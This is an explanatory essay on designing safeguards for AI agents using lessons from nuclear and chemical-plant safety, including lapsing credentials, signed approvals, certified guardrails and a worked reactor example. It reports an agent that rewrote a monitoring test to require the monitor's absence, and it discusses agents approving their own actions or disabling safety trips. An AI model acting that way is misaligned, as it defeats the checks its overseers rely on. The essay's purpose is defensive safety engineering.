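| Independence | Unlike safeguards | Partly in use, as when OpenAI checks an agent's transcript against network records | Nobody knows how often they fail together |

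An ordinary approval prompt is a weak version of the unique signal, because an agent that controls the same computer might be able to click the button itself. In a stronger design, the approver would use a separate device to sign the exact action with a key that the agent's system does not hold. If the agent then changed one number in the request, the signature would no longer match.

An AI agent's access can be designed to lapse when monitoring fails, just as the magnets that hold up a reactor's control rods release them when power fails. The agent's credentials expire after, say, 60 seconds unless the monitoring system renews them. An agent that takes two actions a second could still take up to 120 unobserved actions before its access ends. A ten-second limit would cut that to 20, but brief network faults would then stop useful work.

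Renewal also has to depend on whether alerts reach someone. In OpenAI's Slack case, the monitor kept running while its alerts reached nobody, so a signal that the monitor was on would have renewed the agent's access. It would be better to send a harmless test alert through the whole chain and renew access only if it arrives. In the other case, according to Help Net Security, the agent replaced a software test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. A weak link in a warhead depends on a melting point, which nobody can edit, but its AI counterpart is software, so it has to run where the agent cannot change it.

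### The case for certifying guardrails

Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International argue for certifying the simple guardrails around an AI system rather than the AI itself. To certify a critical part in the usual way, engineers have to understand in detail how it behaves and how it interacts with other parts. They can do this for a short program that blocks any instruction outside fixed limits, but not for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training examples. If the program compares two readings with 1,000 possible values each, it has a million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. The public then has to trust the guardrail rather than the AI, which can remain opaque.

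This works only for limits that someone can write down. A rule such as "do not mislead the operator" is harder to check than a temperature. Kroll and colleagues would add that a guardrail is another component, and that accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They prefer to design the hazard out, and they think developers neglect the managers, deadlines and incentives around the technology. Their point about components limits what a certificate can prove, but it isn't an objection to Bloomfield and Rushby's approach when the limits come from an analysis of the whole system. Chemical plants are among the best places to use that approach because their engineers already have such limits.

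### An agent at a chemical plant

A hypothetical reactor holds 5,000 kilograms of liquid at 80°C. The reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat, and cooling water removes it at the same rate. Above 110°C, the reaction runs out of control. An AI agent may adjust the feed of ingredients and the flow of cooling water, a guardrail keeps each setting within fixed limits, and a person approves large changes. At 100°C, a separate automatic trip with its own temperature sensor shuts off the feed and turns the cooling to maximum.

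The agent decides to raise production. It increases the feed, which lifts the heat to 700 kilowatts, and is about to increase the cooling to match. At that moment the monitor goes down and the agent's access lapses. Both settings are within their limits, but 200 kilowatts now stay in the liquid. Each kilogram takes about 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, so the temperature rises by

$$\frac{200}{5000 \times 2} = 0.02\ \text{°C per second}$$

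or 1.2°C a minute. The reactor would reach the trip in about 17 minutes and the danger point in 25, or sooner if the reaction speeds up as it warms. Stopping the agent halfway has created the hazard.

Making the agent increase the cooling first would help, but if the reactor gets too cold, ingredients can build up unreacted and then react all at once. A better design has the guardrail check the balance between feed and cooling, allows only small steps, and hands control to a simple conventional controller when the agent's access lapses. That controller returns the feed to its last balanced setting. The cooling has to keep running after the feed is off because the material already in the vessel continues to react. The safe state is therefore "feed off, cooling on", which a stop button that cut power to everything would not achieve.

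Now suppose the temperature display sticks at 80°C while the liquid warms. The agent sees nothing wrong, an AI monitor detects no error in the agent's reasoning, and the approver sees the same reading. All three fail from one cause, as the alarms did at Buncefield. The trip still works because it has its own sensor. The cooling water provides another check. At 12 kilograms a second, it should warm by about 10°C as it carries away 500 kilowatts, so a larger rise while the display stays at 80°C would reveal the fault.

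Human approval can also fail because the approver is hurried. Suppose the agent asks to raise the trip temperature from 100°C to 115°C because the trip keeps interrupting production. The request is one of 60 in an eight-hour shift, about one every eight minutes, and the approver accepts it. The trip would then act only after the reaction was out of control. Fixed limits help here too, because the agent can make routine changes within them without asking, so the approver has fewer requests to read. Anthropic gives fewer approval requests as one reason for using sandboxes.

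A rough calculation shows which safeguard to protect most. Suppose the agent chooses a dangerous setting once a year, the guardrail misses one in 100, a careful approver misses one in ten and the trip fails one time in ten. If these failures are independent, the plant can expect

$$1 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. With a hurried approver who misses half, it is one in 2,000 years. If the agent has also been able to disable the trip, it is one in 200. The agent should therefore have no access to the trip at all, with or without approval, and any change to it should go through the plant's own engineers.

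### Borrowing from nuclear command

Officers and soldiers can question, delay or refuse an order. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that if armed forces replace these people with obedient machines, a corrupted order can pass from the top to every weapon without resistance. A hacker, a leader planning a coup or a misaligned system would then need to control only a few points in the network.

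Torges proposes adapting three kinds of safeguard that nuclear states developed for a similar concentration of force. Integrity of command means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which cryptography can authenticate. Containment limits how much of the force any one point in the network can reach, and avoids flaws shared by the whole force. Soundness of command checks the order itself, and may require more than one party to commit the force or allow subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

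He expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment because both protect their control. Soundness, by contrast, limits what commanders can do, and they usually have to agree to it before anyone can build it. The history of US weapons suggests he is too optimistic about integrity and containment. The Army resisted an extra switch in its warheads because it might have made the warheads less reliable, even though it took no authority from any commander. Commanders may object to authentication and containment for the same reason if an order could fail to get through in battle.

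Soundness is also technically difficult to achieve when machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order. Engineers then have to build the ability to refuse into the machines, which could also lead them to reject orders they should follow. Requiring two people to authorize the use of the force avoids this problem, as long as both are free to refuse.

### Criticism of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work say that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies do much of the research. Experts disagree about the risks, and the technology is changing quickly and unpredictably.

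Most of this applies to treaties and international agencies. Inspectors can't count copies of a model the way they count warheads, but this doesn't affect whether an agent's access should lapse when its monitor fails. The speed of change in AI does matter to engineers. Weapon designers could rely on a capacitor melting at the same temperature for decades, whereas an AI developer may replace the model behind a safeguard within months and then has to test the two together again.

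Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without a close likeness. It can provide concepts, point to policies that failed and make ambitious proposals thinkable, and it is useful even to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. This is a fair defence of using the analogy to think about policy, but it is too weak for a safety case, where an engineer has to show that the borrowed device works on the new system. One study she reviews does support an engineering concern, since Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races shows that investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner, much like the overcompensation Sagan feared at nuclear plants.

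Kroll and colleagues criticise treating AI as so new that older safety science does not apply. Chernobyl and *Challenger* involved ignored warnings and pressure to proceed, and AI companies also face deadlines. Other critics accept lessons only from fields that face an intelligent opponent. Protecting nuclear weapons against theft and misuse is such a field, but reactor safety mostly is not, because equipment failures such as a stuck valve are not deliberate. Reactor experience is therefore the better guide to an agent's mistakes and to the people supervising it, while the rules for guarding weapons are more relevant to an agent that looks for ways around its limits.
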